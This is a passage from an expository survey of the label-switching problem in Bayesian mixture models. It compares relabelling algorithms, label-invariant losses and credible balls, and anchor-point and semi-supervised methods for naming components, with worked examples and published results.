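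Rodriguez and Walker also devised a data-based method that uses the observations and their sampled allocations to estimate a centre and a spread for each cluster. It then permutes the labels in each draw so that observations lie close to the centre for their label.

### Single observations as pivots

Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015), in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, reduce the pivot to one observation per group. They count how often each pair of observations falls in the same component, which does not depend on the labels, and use these counts to group the observations. From each group they choose a pivotal unit, an observation that almost never shares a component with the other groups' units. They then relabel every draw without minimising anything, giving label 1 to the component containing the first unit, label 2 to the component containing the second,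 and so on.

If two pivotal units land in the same component, the rule fails and the draw has to be discarded. Egidi and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing the units on simulated data with four groups. In two of their three designs, the best choices kept more than 99% of the draws. In the third, where the groups were close together, the best kept 51% and the worst 8%. The first iterative version of ECR also estimated all four means more accurately there than any of the choices they reported.

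The algorithm chooses a pivotal unit only because of how the draws group it. Nobody has checked what the unit is, so it is not a case with a known label, though it might look like one.

### Probabilities for the permutations

The methods so far use one permutation per draw, even when another is almost as good. Sperrin, Jaki and Wit (2009), in *Probabilistic relabelling strategies for the label switching problem in Bayesian mixture models*, treat the correct permutation as missing data. Their algorithm uses the current parameter estimates to compute how well each permutation explains the draw's allocation of the observations, and rescales the results to probabilities. It then re-estimates the parameters by averaging over all draws and permutations, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

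This lets the analyst measure uncertainty about the labels. When Sperrin and colleagues fitted the galaxy data with three or four components, one permutation nearly always stood out. With five, two permutations often had substantial probabilities, which they took as a sign that two components might be better merged.

The price is that the algorithm needs the probability of every permutation, so it cannot take the shortcut through the assignment problem. (The version of pivotal reordering in Papastamoulis's package also checks all k! permutations, but it doesn't have to, because the sum of products splits into k² terms.)

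### How the methods compare

Papastamoulis timed all eight methods in the package. One test used the lengths of 256 snappers, fitted with five normal components and 10,000 draws. Another used 280 simulated points from nine groups in two dimensions, with 15,000 draws. The times are in seconds and cover only the relabelling:

| Method | What it matches | Snappers | Nine groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering constraint | one parameter | 0.1 | 0.1 |
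| ECR | allocations, to a pivot | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Pivotal reordering | all parameters, to a pivot | 3.5 | not run |
| Data-based | observations, to cluster centres | 11.4 | 61.1 |
| ECR, pivot updated from probabilities | allocations | 13.4 | 50.2 |
| ECR, pivot updated from allocations | allocations | 17.8 | 58.1 |
| Stephens | classification probabilities | 56.9 | 431.3 |
| Probabilistic | every permutation, by likelihood | 613.7 | not run |

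The two missing entries are for the methods that check every permutation, and nine components have 362,880 permutations. Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos had earlier reported a larger gap in running time on the galaxy data, where ECR took 1.56 seconds, Stephens's algorithm took 256.68 seconds, and both gave essentially the same estimates.

The differences in accuracy were much smaller. On 100 simulated points from four groups, every relabelling method put 94% of the points in the right group, while an ordering constraint put 83% there. With nine groups, all five relabelling methods that Papastamoulis ran scored 92.9%, and the ordering constraint scored 83.6%.

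With the snappers, any two of the eight methods grouped at least 99% of the fish the same way, so an analyst who checked only the groupings would have missed that the methods differed on the parameters. Under Stephens's algorithm and all three versions of ECR, the component with the largest mean usually had a mean near 12, but sometimes between 5 and 6. Pivotal reordering and the data-based method gave results much like sorting by mean.

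Zhu and Fan (2018), in *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models*, compared six methods that can handle large problems. Besides pivotal reordering and ECR, they included:

- Celeux's method, which keeps running averages of the parameters and matches each new draw to them, with distances scaled by the variances.
- A method of Frühwirth-Schnatter's, which clusters the components from all draws by k-means and discards any draw with two components in one cluster.
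- Cron and West's method, which is close to ECR but uses each observation's most probable component and solves the matching with the Hungarian algorithm.
- Their own method, which permutes each new draw to keep the total variance of the parameters as small as possible.

The first two columns of results show the share of 100 simulated observations that each method put in the wrong group. The last column shows how long relabelling took for a simulated three-dimensional image with 40,000 points and two groups.

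| Method | Three groups | Five groups | Image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeux | 33% | 26% | 3.00 |
| Frühwirth-Schnatter | 24% | 21% | 0.39 |
| Pivotal reordering | 30% | 22% | 0.48 |
| Cron and West | 37% | 22% | 113.26 |
| ECR | 29% | 19% | 18.46 |
| Minimum variance | 31% | 19% | 1.39 |

These error rates are high partly because the groups overlap heavily. In the three-group problem, even someone who knew the true parameters would misclassify about 24% of observations on average. On the image, where the groups were better separated, all six methods had an error rate of 7.5%.

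Frühwirth-Schnatter's method has the lowest error in the first column, but it needed about 27,000 extra draws to get 60,000 usable ones, and about 90,000 extra with five groups. Zhu and Fan also distrust its parameter estimates, because the discarded draws are not a random selection. Celeux's method assigned every observation from one of the five groups to the wrong group, because components with small variances dominated its scaled distances. Zhu and Fan recommend neither as a general method. They found no clear winner among the other four and suggest choosing the one that needs the least computation, which means matching parameters when there are many observations and matching allocations when there are many parameters.

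Sperrin and colleagues also found that no method was best overall, though sorting by mean looked best in one of their simulations. They generated 100 data sets of 50 observations each, from equal groups with means of 0 and 2. Sorting gave average estimates of −0.02 and 1.90 for the means, while Stephens's algorithm gave 0.64 and 1.24. They attribute the difference to the many draws in which both components were in the middle of the data, with similar means and different variances.

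Sorting probably did well by luck, because it pushes the estimated means apart, which offset the pull towards the middle. When the true means were 0 and 0.1, with 100 observations per data set, sorting estimated them as −0.60 and 0.67, while Stephens's algorithm gave −0.22 and 0.27.

### Relabelling as a hidden constraint

Jasra and colleagues argue that a relabelling algorithm is "an automatic way to apply (or induce) an identifiability constraint", and that statisticians underappreciate this. Let Q be the final table from Stephens's algorithm. Apart from ties, every set of parameter values has exactly one labelling that comes closest to Q. Let C_Q be the region of parameter space where the values are already in that labelling. Relabelling moves every draw into C_Q, just as sorting moves every draw into the region where the means are in order, so it changes the prior in the same way.

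On the crab data, Jasra and colleagues found that Stephens's algorithm reproduced the rule μ₁ < μ₂ exactly, though they stress that this does not hold in general.

The argument seems correct, and the new prior is odd because it depends on the data. An analyst who sorts by mean can choose the rule before seeing any data, but C_Q depends on Q, which comes from the draws.

Relabelling can also cut off the tails of a posterior, as sorting does. Sperrin and colleagues saw this when they applied a method that matches parameters to 50 observations from two overlapping groups. ECR avoids a hard cut because it restricts the allocations, and any allocation is compatible with any parameter values. Its pivot still comes from the draws, so the objection about the prior applies to it too.

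Stephens's thesis offered two defences. In the "revisionist Bayes" defence, the analyst accepts that the model has changed. The original prior did not give the components the separate identities the analyst wanted, so the analyst goes back and adopts a model that does. Jasra and colleagues expect many Bayesians to find this unsatisfactory, but they themselves consider it credible because nobody can interpret a component's parameters without some way of telling the components apart.

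Under the "mode hunter" defence, the permutations are only a device for minimising a particular loss and involve no claim about the model. The analyst may report only the quantity the loss was designed for, which for the Kullback-Leibler algorithm is the table of classification probabilities. Analysts routinely also average the means, variances and weights of the relabelled draws, and to justify that they need the revisionist defence.

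### The 454 plants

Jasra and colleagues tested relabelling on a case where the components hardly differ. In 1948 the statistician C. R. Rao had analysed the heights of 454 plants of two types as a mixture of two normal distributions. The histogram has a single hump. Jasra and colleagues added a little random noise to undo the rounding of the heights, ran a tempered sampler for 10,000 iterations after it had settled, and applied Stephens's algorithm:

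| Estimate | Raw draws | Relabelled draws |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of component 1 (cm) | 13.824 | 13.747 |
| Mean of component 2 (cm) | 13.819 | 13.897 |
| Variance of component 1 | 3.773 | 4.690 |
| Variance of component 2 | 3.66 | 3.075 |
| Weight of component 1 | 0.519 | 0.804 |

The raw weight is near one half because the labels switched often. After relabelling, component 1 accounts for 80% of the plants, whereas Rao had estimated a much more even split, with a weight of 0.566. Jasra and colleagues think the algorithm correctly isolated one copy of the mode, and that the result shows a single component explains the heights well enough.

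The figure of 0.804 is weaker evidence than it looks, though they may be right about the plants. When two components overlap almost completely, each plant's classification probabilities are close to the weights themselves, whatever its height. Matching those probabilities across draws then amounts to giving label 1 to the heavier component every time. If the data contained no information about the weight, so that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the heavier component would still have an average weight of 0.75. The plant components differ somewhat in variance, so this applies only roughly, but the relabelling could account for much of the increase from 0.519 to 0.804.

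The relabelled output also does not show a botanist which type of plant component 1 is. Exchanging the labels in every draw would have met the algorithm's criterion equally well, as in the example with three observations.

Two methods can find the same groups and number them differently, so Papastamoulis's package has to account for the numbering whenever it compares methods. If the user supplies the true groups, the package renumbers each method's output to match them as well as possible. The 94% accuracy on simulated data could be measured only because Papastamoulis had generated the data and knew the groups.

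Nobody had recorded the ages of the snappers, which is why their lengths look like a mixture. For these data, the package renumbers the output of seven methods to match the eighth, and can report only how closely the methods agree.

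## Summaries that do not depend on labels, 2000 to 2026

An analyst can answer many questions about the snappers without numbering the components. The names of the groups do not affect whether two fish belong to the same group, or what share of fish exceed a given length.

To see which questions are of this kind, take one draw in which 30% of the population is in a group with mean −1 and 70% in a group with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then exchange the labels:

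| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of component 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Probability that an observation at 3 is in component 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Density of the whole population at 3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Smallest of the means | −1 | −1 |
| Probability that observations at −1 and 3 share a group | near 0 | near 0 |
| Mean of the group most likely to contain an observation at 3 | 3 | 3 |

A quantity g is invariant if g(θ) = g(σ(θ)) for every permutation σ of the labels. The symmetric posterior of a k-component mixture splits into k! regions, one for each labelling, and an invariant quantity has the same distribution in all of them. Its average over one region therefore equals its average over the whole posterior, so an analyst can average the raw draws whether or not the labels have switched. The smallest component mean is invariant, so sorting the components by mean within each draw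 gives a valid estimate of it.

John Geweke based *Interpretation and inference in mixture models* (2007) on the distinction between quantities that depend on component labels and those that do not. Predictions stay the same when the labels are permuted, so they raise no problem of interpretation. Classification depends on the labels, so it needs a valid ordering constraint and perhaps also a very large sample. Geweke also argued, against some then-recent publications, that simple and widely used samplers reliably recover the entire posterior.

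Jasra and colleagues had come close to the opposite view two years earlier. They thought the usual Gibbs sampler was often not worth programming because it was too likely to fail to converge. Part of this disagreement disappears for questions whose answers do not depend on the labels. In the four-group simulation, their Gibbs sampler never left one of the 24 copies of the mode, but that copy gives the same predictions as all 24 together. The problem remains if the sampler misses a mode that is not a copy, as happened with the crab data. Predictions and groupings will then be wrong under any labelling, so "reliably" seems too strong.

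### Losses that ignore labels

Averaging works for a single number, such as a density or a probability, but the groupings {1,2},{3,4} and {1,2,3},{4} have no obvious average. The analyst has to choose one grouping to report, which requires a loss function.

A label-invariant loss is one that satisfies

L(a, θ) = L(a, σ(θ)) for every permutation σ

where a is the report. Celeux, Hurn and Robert proposed using such losses in *Computational and Inferential Difficulties with Mixture Posterior Distributions*, since a symmetric posterior makes posterior means useless. Hurn, Justel and Robert applied the idea in 2003 to mixtures of regressions, in which each hidden group has its own regression line. For any candidate report, the analyst averages the loss over the draws, then searches for the candidate with the lowest average. There is rarely a formula for the answer, so the search often uses simulated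 annealing, a random search that accepts some worse candidates early on to avoid getting stuck.

Stephens's loss, the minimum over all relabellings of a draw, also meets this definition. After running a relabelling algorithm, however, the analyst usually keeps the permutations and applies them before averaging every other parameter. With Celeux, Hurn and Robert's approach, the analyst keeps only the report that minimises the loss and needs a separate loss for each further question.

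### Counting pairs

To group observations, Hurn, Justel and Robert used a loss that counts the pairs of observations that either the reported grouping or the true grouping, but not both, puts together. Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, trace this loss to David Binder, who studied such losses in 1978.

Let pᵢⱼ be the co-membership probability of observations i and j, the posterior probability that they belong to the same component. The share of draws that put them together estimates it. The expected loss of a report is a sum over all pairs, in which each pair contributes

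- 1 − pᵢⱼ if the report puts i and j together
- pᵢⱼ if the report puts them apart.

Suppose a sampler produces three draws for four observations: 1122, 2211 and 1112, where each digit labels the component assigned to one observation. The first two draws describe the same grouping.

| Pair | Draws that put it together | Co-membership probability | Cost in {1,2},{3,4} | Cost in {1,2,3},{4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
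| 1 and 2 | all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1112 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 4 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1112 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 and 4 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1122 and 2211 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | | | 1 | 2 |

The grouping {1,2},{3,4} has an expected loss of 1, against 2 for {1,2,3},{4}. No other grouping does better than the first, because it makes the choice with the lower expected loss for every pair of observations. An analyst who ignored label switching and gave each observation its most common label would get 1112, which is the second grouping, even though two of the three draws have the first.

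Making the lower-loss choice for each pair of observations does not always produce a valid grouping. With three observations and the draws 112, 122 and 111, observations 1 and 2 are together in two draws out of three, and so are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are together in only one. No grouping can put 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 while keeping 1 and 3 apart. The analyst must therefore compare whole groupings, of which there are 15 for four observations, 115,975 for ten and about 52 trillion for twenty.

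Binder's loss also allows different penalties for the two errors. If the penalty is l₁ for wrongly separating a pair and l₂ for wrongly joining it, joining has the lower expected loss when pᵢⱼ is greater than l₂ / (l₁ + l₂). With equal penalties, this threshold is one half. A biologist who would rather miss a relationship between two genes than report a false one could set l₂ to four times l₁, which raises the threshold to 0.8.

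### Measuring distance in bits

Counting pairs gives odd results for large groups. Suppose 100 observations really form two groups of 50. Merging the two groups wrongly joins 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, while leaving every observation on its own wrongly separates 2,450 pairs. With equal penalties, the loss is therefore slightly lower for 100 separate groups than for one. Wade and Ghahramani call this kind of behaviour counterintuitive and say that the loss penalises merging clusters more than splitting them.

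They recommend the variation of information instead, which Marina Meilă had developed for comparing clusterings. Pick an observation at random and reveal its group in one clustering. How many bits of uncertainty remain about its group in the other? The variation of information is the average answer in one direction plus the average answer in the other. Equivalently,

VI(c, ĉ) = 2H(c, ĉ) − H(c) − H(ĉ)

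where H(c) is the entropy of a clustering, the sum of −p log₂ p over its groups, with p the fraction of observations in each. The joint entropy H(c, ĉ) applies the same formula to the overlaps between the groups of the two clusterings.

The groupings {1,2},{3,4} and {1,2,3},{4} have entropies of 1 and 0.811 bits and a joint entropy of 1.5 bits, so the distance between them is 1.189 bits. Over the three draws, the expected loss is 0.40 bits for the first grouping and 0.79 bits for the second, so the first is still preferred. For the two groups of 50, the loss is now 1 bit for merging everything and 5.64 bits for separating everything.

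This seems closer to what most people want from a clustering, but the analyst still has to choose the loss, because the data do not determine it. Someone who only cares whether pairs of items match may reasonably prefer to count pairs. Different losses can lead to different conclusions, just as different ordering constraints can. But using a loss requires the analyst to decide openly which errors matter, unlike sorting by mean or variance.

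The variation of information takes more computing than the pairwise loss, because calculating its expected value exactly requires every draw, not just the table of co-membership probabilities. For N observations and M draws, evaluating one candidate takes on the order of MN² operations. Wade and Ghahramani approximate the relevant part of the expected loss with a lower bound that requires only the table, which reduces this to N². Their search starts from one grouping and considers nearby ones that merge two clusters or split one. It moves to the best of these and stops when nothing improves. The result depends on the starting point, so they advise several restarts. In almost all their examples, the best grouping the search found was one that the sampler had never visited.

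### Credible balls

Analysts commonly show their uncertainty about a clustering by plotting the co-membership probabilities as a heat map, but different distributions over clusterings can produce the same one. Suppose that half the draws put three observations in one group and the other half put them in three separate groups. Every pair then has a co-membership probability of one half. Now suppose that a quarter of the draws put all three together, and each of the three possible pairs is grouped without the third observation in another quarter. Every pair still has a probability of one half. Yet three quarters of the draws in the second case have exactly two groups, while none in the first do.

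Wade and Ghahramani replace the heat map with a credible ball, the clustering counterpart of a 95% interval. It is the smallest ball around the reported grouping that contains at least 95% of the posterior probability. The analyst finds it by measuring the distance from the reported grouping to every draw and taking the smallest radius that includes at least 95% of the draws.

In the four-observation example, two draws are at distance 0 and one is at 1.189. A 60% ball has radius 0 and contains only {1,2},{3,4}. A 95% ball has radius 1.189 and contains nine of the 15 possible groupings, including the one with all observations together and the one with all of them apart, neither of which appeared in any draw. With hundreds of observations, such a ball contains too many groupings to list usefully, so Wade and Ghahramani describe it by the most distant groupings overall, the most distant among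 those with the fewest clusters, and the most distant among those with the most clusters. In practice they consider only groupings that the sampler produced, so in this example all three are {1,2,3},{4}.

When the paper came out in a journal, a published comment, *Discussion on Bayesian Cluster Analysis* (2018), praised credible balls as much easier to interpret than tables of co-membership probabilities. It also raised the question of whether they are confidence balls in the frequentist sense. A 95% credible ball contains the true grouping with probability 95% if the model and prior are right, but this doesn't guarantee that 95% of such balls would contain the truth if someone repeated the study many times.

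### When the number of groups varies

Relabelling algorithms normally assume that every draw has the same number of components. Co-membership probabilities can be computed even when that number varies, because two observations are either in the same group or in different groups, however many groups a draw has.

This suits samplers like the one that Newman (2025), in *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models*, describes. For many common mixtures, the means, variances and weights can be integrated out exactly, leaving a posterior for the groupings alone. Newman's algorithm repeats the following steps:

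1. Pick a component at random, then pick one of its observations at random and remove it.
2. If that leaves the component empty, delete it and give its number to the last component.
3. Compute how well the observation fits each remaining component, and how well it would fit a new component of its own.
4. Choose among these options at random, with probabilities proportional to the resulting weights.

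Step 2 exchanges labels only for bookkeeping, so the label "component 3" does not identify a lasting group. Because the sampler picks a component first, it also quickly removes groups that the data do not support. With 10,000 observations in five components, it picks a component with a single member once every five steps on average. A sampler that picked observations uniformly would pick that member once every 10,000 steps on average.

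Newman forbids empty components because a division into two groups and an empty third is the same as a division into two. The number of groups then has a clear meaning and comes directly from the draws. In tests on simulated data, the method consistently found the right number. An analyst can build a single consensus grouping from the co-membership probabilities, for example by minimising the pairwise loss.

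A summary that does not depend on labels can still depend heavily on the prior. Jasra and colleagues reanalysed the galaxy velocities with a different sampler, treating the number of components as unknown. The most probable number was 6 when the prior standard deviation of the component means equalled the range of the data, but 30, the largest number they allowed, when it was a tenth of that range.

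### Comparing models without a typical draw

Label switching can also spoil a comparison between models, even though the likelihood is invariant. The widely used deviance information criterion (DIC) is an example. The deviance D(θ) is −2 times the log-likelihood, so a lower value means a better fit. The criterion adds a penalty for complexity to the average deviance over the draws:

DIC = average of D(θ) + p, where p = average of D(θ) − D(average of θ)

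The penalty p is supposed to estimate the effective number of parameters, but it relies on the average of θ, which depends on the labels. For two equally large groups at −1 and 3, that average puts both means at 1, where the deviance is about 2.7 higher per observation. With 100 observations, the estimate would be roughly −270 parameters.

Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026), in *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, replace the penalty with half the variance of the deviance across draws. Every term in the new score is invariant, and an analyst stores only one number per draw. The leading alternative, the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), is also invariant but requires one number for each independent unit in every draw.

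They tested the score on factor analysis, in which several measurements depend on one hidden factor. Reversing the signs of all the factor's effects leaves the likelihood unchanged, so signs can switch just as labels do. They simulated 1,200 data sets and fitted a model with 18 parameters to each, using four chains. The old penalty averaged −1,307 and the new one 19.0. The chains had different signs in 1,065 cases, and the old penalty was negative in exactly those cases. The other 135 are close to the one in eight expected if each chain's sign is random, so whether the old criterion worked depended largely on chance.

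Across the test conditions, the new score typically differed from the WAIC by 1 to 2 points, and the old one by 137 to 5,237. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh also report good agreement for mixtures of growth curves. Their proof that the new score and the WAIC converge assumes that the posterior approaches a normal distribution. Mixtures with too many components do not generally satisfy this assumption, so for them the evidence for the new score comes from the simulations.

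### Questions about named categories

Jasra and colleagues consider label-invariant losses more satisfactory than ordering constraints from a Bayesian point of view, and call the method "a fully Bayesian procedure". With these losses, the analyst draws conclusions from the original model and data, without changing the prior after seeing the output. This seems right, and it is a strong reason to leave the labels unresolved when only predictions or a grouping are needed.

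In their own work they use both invariant losses and relabelling. For a single question, such as how to cluster the data, they often use an invariant loss because it takes less programming than relabelling. When they want many label-dependent quantities they relabel, since otherwise each quantity would need its own loss and simulated annealing run. They also warn that an invariant loss may not suit a given decision.

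That limitation can be serious in a medical decision. Suppose a two-component mixture fits a blood measurement well, and a doctor wants to treat the patients in the component called "ill". Treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, and leaving an ill one untreated has a loss of 5. This loss is not invariant, because exchanging the names changes who should get the treatment. If the prior and likelihood are symmetric, every patient has a probability of one half of being in the "ill" component. The expected loss is then 0.5 with treatment and 2.5 without, so treating everyone minimizes expected loss, whatever the measurements show.

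The calculation is correct, because nothing in the model connects either component with illness. An answer of one half at least reflects that lack of information, and some recent concept-based models likewise show uncertainty about concepts that their training does not settle. Relabelling the draws would give each patient a more decisive probability of belonging to a particular component, but that component would still have no connection with illness.

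The doctor can still use the co-membership probabilities. A new patient might have a 95% chance of belonging to the same group as an earlier one. If a separate test has confirmed that the earlier patient is ill, and the groups divide the ill from the healthy, the new patient is probably ill too.

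## Labelled cases and unequal priors, 2004 to 2026

If the doctor's model has to keep the patient with the confirmed illness in the component named "ill", exchanging the names would put this patient in the wrong component. The two labellings therefore no longer fit equally well. The confirmed diagnosis is an anchor, which is outside information that ties a label to a particular component. A prior that treats the components differently can also be an anchor.

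Chung, Loken and Schafer (2004), in *Difficulties in Drawing Inferences With Finite-Mixture Models*, proposed using asymmetric prior information as an alternative to ordering constraints and relabelling. They found that small amounts of it could reduce label switching, and that assigning just one observation to each component in advance might effectively eliminate it.

### The odds between two labellings

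A short calculation shows how much an anchor achieves. Compare a set of parameter values with the same set after exchanging the labels. The unlabelled observations, however many there are, cancel from the ratio:

posterior odds = ratio of prior densities × likelihood ratio of the labelled cases

Take the two normal groups from the earlier example, with means of −1 and 3 and standard deviations of 1. Suppose the prior is symmetric and the analyst assigns observation x₁ to the first group and x₂ to the second. Then the right labelling is favoured by

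log odds = (3 − (−1)) × (x₂ − x₁) = 4(x₂ − x₁)

Observations at −1 and 3 give odds of about 9 million to 1, while observations at 0.8 and 1.2, in the gap between the groups, give only 5 to 1. About 2% of the first group lies above 1, closer to the other group's mean. An anchor chosen from these observations fits better with the names exchanged, even though its label is correct.

Chung and colleagues worked with a mixture of two exponential distributions, which are common models for waiting times. If their means are 1 and 3, the multiplier is 1 − 1/3 instead of 4. Observations at 1 and 3, each equal to its group's mean, then give odds of 3.8 to 1, while observations at 0.1 and 10 give odds of 735 to 1. One observation per component can be more than enough or almost useless, depending on the values observed.

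### Priors that differ between components

Suppose an analyst has the heights of many adults but no record of their sex. Stan's *Inferences supported by mixtures* gives male and female as an example of components that an analyst can sometimes pick out, there by ordering the parameters. An expert could instead give the two means different priors, such as normal distributions centred on 164 cm for women and 176 cm for men, each with standard deviation s. If those are also the true means, the right labelling is favoured by

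log odds = (176 − 164) × (176 − 164) / s² = 144 / s²

With s = 4 the odds are about 8,100 to 1, but with s = 12 they are 2.7 to 1. An expert who knows which group is taller but expresses this through very wide priors barely fixes the labels.

Unlike an ordering constraint, such a prior excludes no values, so it does not cut through a mode when the components overlap. But if the expert attached the two priors to the wrong sexes, the odds would be 8,100 to 1 in favour of labelling the men as women, and measuring more people of unknown sex would not correct this.

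### Anchor points chosen from the data

In *Anchored Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, Kunkel and Peruggia (2018) turned the practice of assigning observations to components in advance into a general method. Their model is an ordinary mixture of k components, except that a few observations, called anchor points, belong to specified components with probability one. They proved that every permitted grouping of the observations has exactly one labelling if and only if at least k − 1 components have an anchor point. Exchanging the names of two components without anchor points changes nothing, but when only one component lacks them, any exchange of names would move an anchor point out of its specified component.

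Unlike relabelling, anchoring also rules out some groupings. Two observations anchored to different components can never share a group, even if they belong together.

These anchor points need not contain outside information. By default, Kunkel and Peruggia select them with a modified EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the components and anchoring the observations most likely to belong to each. They also tried choosing the points that make the odds between labellings as uneven as possible. These are the smallest and largest observations for two normal groups with equal variances, and the observations nearest to and farthest from the centre for two groups with the same mean.

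Sorting by mean would be useless in the second case, where Kunkel and Peruggia simulated 80 observations from two groups centred on 0, with variances of 2.25 and 0.25. The EM method anchored the lowest and highest observations (−3.30 and 3.55) to the wide group and two observations near −0.16 to the narrow one. The posteriors of the two variances were further apart than after Stephens's relabelling, though Kunkel and Peruggia note that the anchor points may be the reason.

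On the galaxy velocities, they fitted five components with one anchor point each. To measure how firmly the labels were fixed, they estimated the probability that the favoured labelling would have with unlimited data, which was 0.9982 for the EM method and 0.9994 for the other. Choosing the anchor points took 10.5 and 13.8 seconds, compared with 658 seconds for Stephens's relabelling and 123 seconds for the data-based method.

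The methods disagreed most about the second component. With the EM anchors, its estimated mean was 17.3 thousand km/s, with a posterior standard deviation of 2.1. After Stephens's relabelling, the mean was 20.1 and the standard deviation 10.5. Kunkel and Peruggia attribute the concentration near 17 to the anchor point, a galaxy at 16.084. The spread is probably also smaller because an anchored component is never empty, so its mean never comes from the prior alone, which here had a standard deviation of 52. The extra precision therefore depends on assuming that this galaxy belongs to component 2, which nobody had checked.

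Anchor points chosen this way are a constraint learned from the data, like the one that Jasra and colleagues found hidden in relabelling. Kunkel and Peruggia acknowledge this and describe their method as a data-dependent prior. Writing the constraint into the model is an improvement, because others can examine it there. But the names still mean nothing, since under Kunkel and Peruggia's numbering convention component 1 is the one whose anchor point comes first in the data file. A probability of 0.9982 shows only that each name will stay with the component the analyst assigned it to.

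Analysts also cannot use the fit to the data to decide when to stop adding anchor points. Kunkel and Peruggia proved that, with equal weights, the best model with one more anchor point always fits at least as well. They then simulated sets of ten observations from two groups. When the group means were 2.75 standard deviations apart, extra anchor points made little difference to predictions for new data. When the means were only 0.25 apart, many anchor points made the predictions worse. They recommend using the fewest anchor points that make the labelling unique. A follow-up, *Statistical inference with anchored Bayesian mixture of regressions models* (2019), extends the method to groups that each have their own regression line.

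### Samples with some real labels

When the groups of some cases are known, the likelihood can include both labelled and unlabelled cases. A case known to come from component j contributes wⱼ f(x; θⱼ), and an unlabelled case contributes the sum of such terms over all components. *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (2025) describes partly labelled data as an intermediate setting between clustering and ordinary classification.

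Wu, Wang and McLachlan (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models*, apply this to two classes with Weibull distributions, which engineers use to model equipment lifetimes. Without labels, the two components are identifiable only up to permutation. Wu and colleagues state that partial labels resolve the permutation provided both classes have a positive probability of appearing among the labelled cases. Labels from only one class would be enough to name both components, because the other class must be the remaining component.

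They were mainly interested in experts who leave the hardest cases unlabelled. They simulated 500 observations from each of six mixtures, repeated this 500 times, and compared classifiers by their excess error, which is their error rate minus the lowest achievable rate. When half the labels were missing at random, the excess error was 1.5 to 2 times as high as with every label. When the missing half was heavily concentrated on ambiguous cases, and the model included this pattern, the excess error was 4 to 6.5 times smaller than with every label.

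Deleting labels can help because the gaps show where the expert found the classes hard to tell apart, and so where the boundary between them lies. Wu and colleagues prove that a classifier with all the labels and a record of which cases were hard would, in theory, do at least as well. The simulated experts also behaved exactly as the model assumed. In *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that for two exponential distributions, whether the gaps more than make up for the lost labels depends on the parameters.

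In Wu and colleagues' model, the chance that a label is missing depends on the square of the log-odds between the two classes. Exchanging the class names reverses the sign of the log-odds but leaves the square unchanged. The missing labels therefore show where the boundary is, but only the labelled cases can show which class is on which side.

A test on real lifetimes gave more modest results. Wu and colleagues used seven classifiers to rank 194 failed hard drives of two models from clear to ambiguous, then removed the labels from the more ambiguous drives. With every label, the error rate in predicting a drive's model was 42.7%. With labels on only the clearest 60% of drives, it was 46.7% when the analysis ignored the pattern of missing labels and 39.1% when it used the pattern. Calling every drive the more common model would give an error rate of 49.5%, so lifetime is a poor guide to a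 drive's model.

When experts skip hard cases, the cases they do label are the ones that make good anchors. If an analyst instead sends an expert only the puzzling cases, naming the components is riskier, because the labels are more likely to be wrong and even the correct ones give little information about which component is which.

### How many labels are enough

Suppose the components are identifiable up to permutation and are far enough apart that each labelled case clearly belongs to one of them. Then k − 1 correctly labelled cases, each from a different component, are enough to fix the labels of all k components, for the same reason that k − 1 anchored components are.

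An analyst who labels cases at random will need more, because some will come from components that already have a name. If the components are equally common and j of them have appeared, the next case comes from a new one with probability (k − j)/k, which takes k/(k − j) cases on average. Adding these waits until k − 1 components have appeared gives

k × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

| Components | Labels needed if well chosen | Average needed if random |
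|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 19.3 |
| 16 | 15 | 38.1 |

Rare components take longer. If two components each make up 1% of the population, at least one has to appear, which takes 50 random cases on average.

Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, show that the number of labelled cases needed still grows roughly as k log k when the components overlap and the analyst has only estimated them, provided the right naming fits better on average than any other. Their preferred method computes log(wⱼ f(x; θⱼ)) for each labelled case and each component, then sums the results by name to give a table of names against components. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment from this table. A simpler method counts each labelled case as a vote for the component it most probably belongs to. With two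 heavily overlapping normal components, voting needed about four times as many labels as the preferred method.

They also tested the methods on images of handwritten digits, mislabelling 10% of the labelled cases. The likelihood method recovered the names of all ten components almost every time with fewer than 40 labels. But they had built each component from images of a single digit, so the components were certain to match the categories.

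For two components, the effect of wrong labels is easy to work out. Castelli and Cover had treated this case in 1995, according to Dan and colleagues, as a choice between two hypotheses. Suppose there are m independent labels, each right with probability r, and a of them agree with labelling A. The other m − a agree with labelling B, so

Pr(labels | A) = rᵃ (1 − r)ᵐ⁻ᵃ

Pr(labels | B) = rᵐ⁻ᵃ (1 − r)ᵃ

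log odds of A over B = (2a − m) × log( r / (1 − r) )

if A and B were equally probable beforehand. As long as r is above one half, the odds favour whichever labelling agrees with more of the labels. The analyst therefore picks the wrong one when most of the labels are wrong. With five labels and r = 0.8, the probability of three, four or five wrong labels is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

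or about 5.8%. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Labels | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 32% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 25% | 1.2% | under 0.001% |

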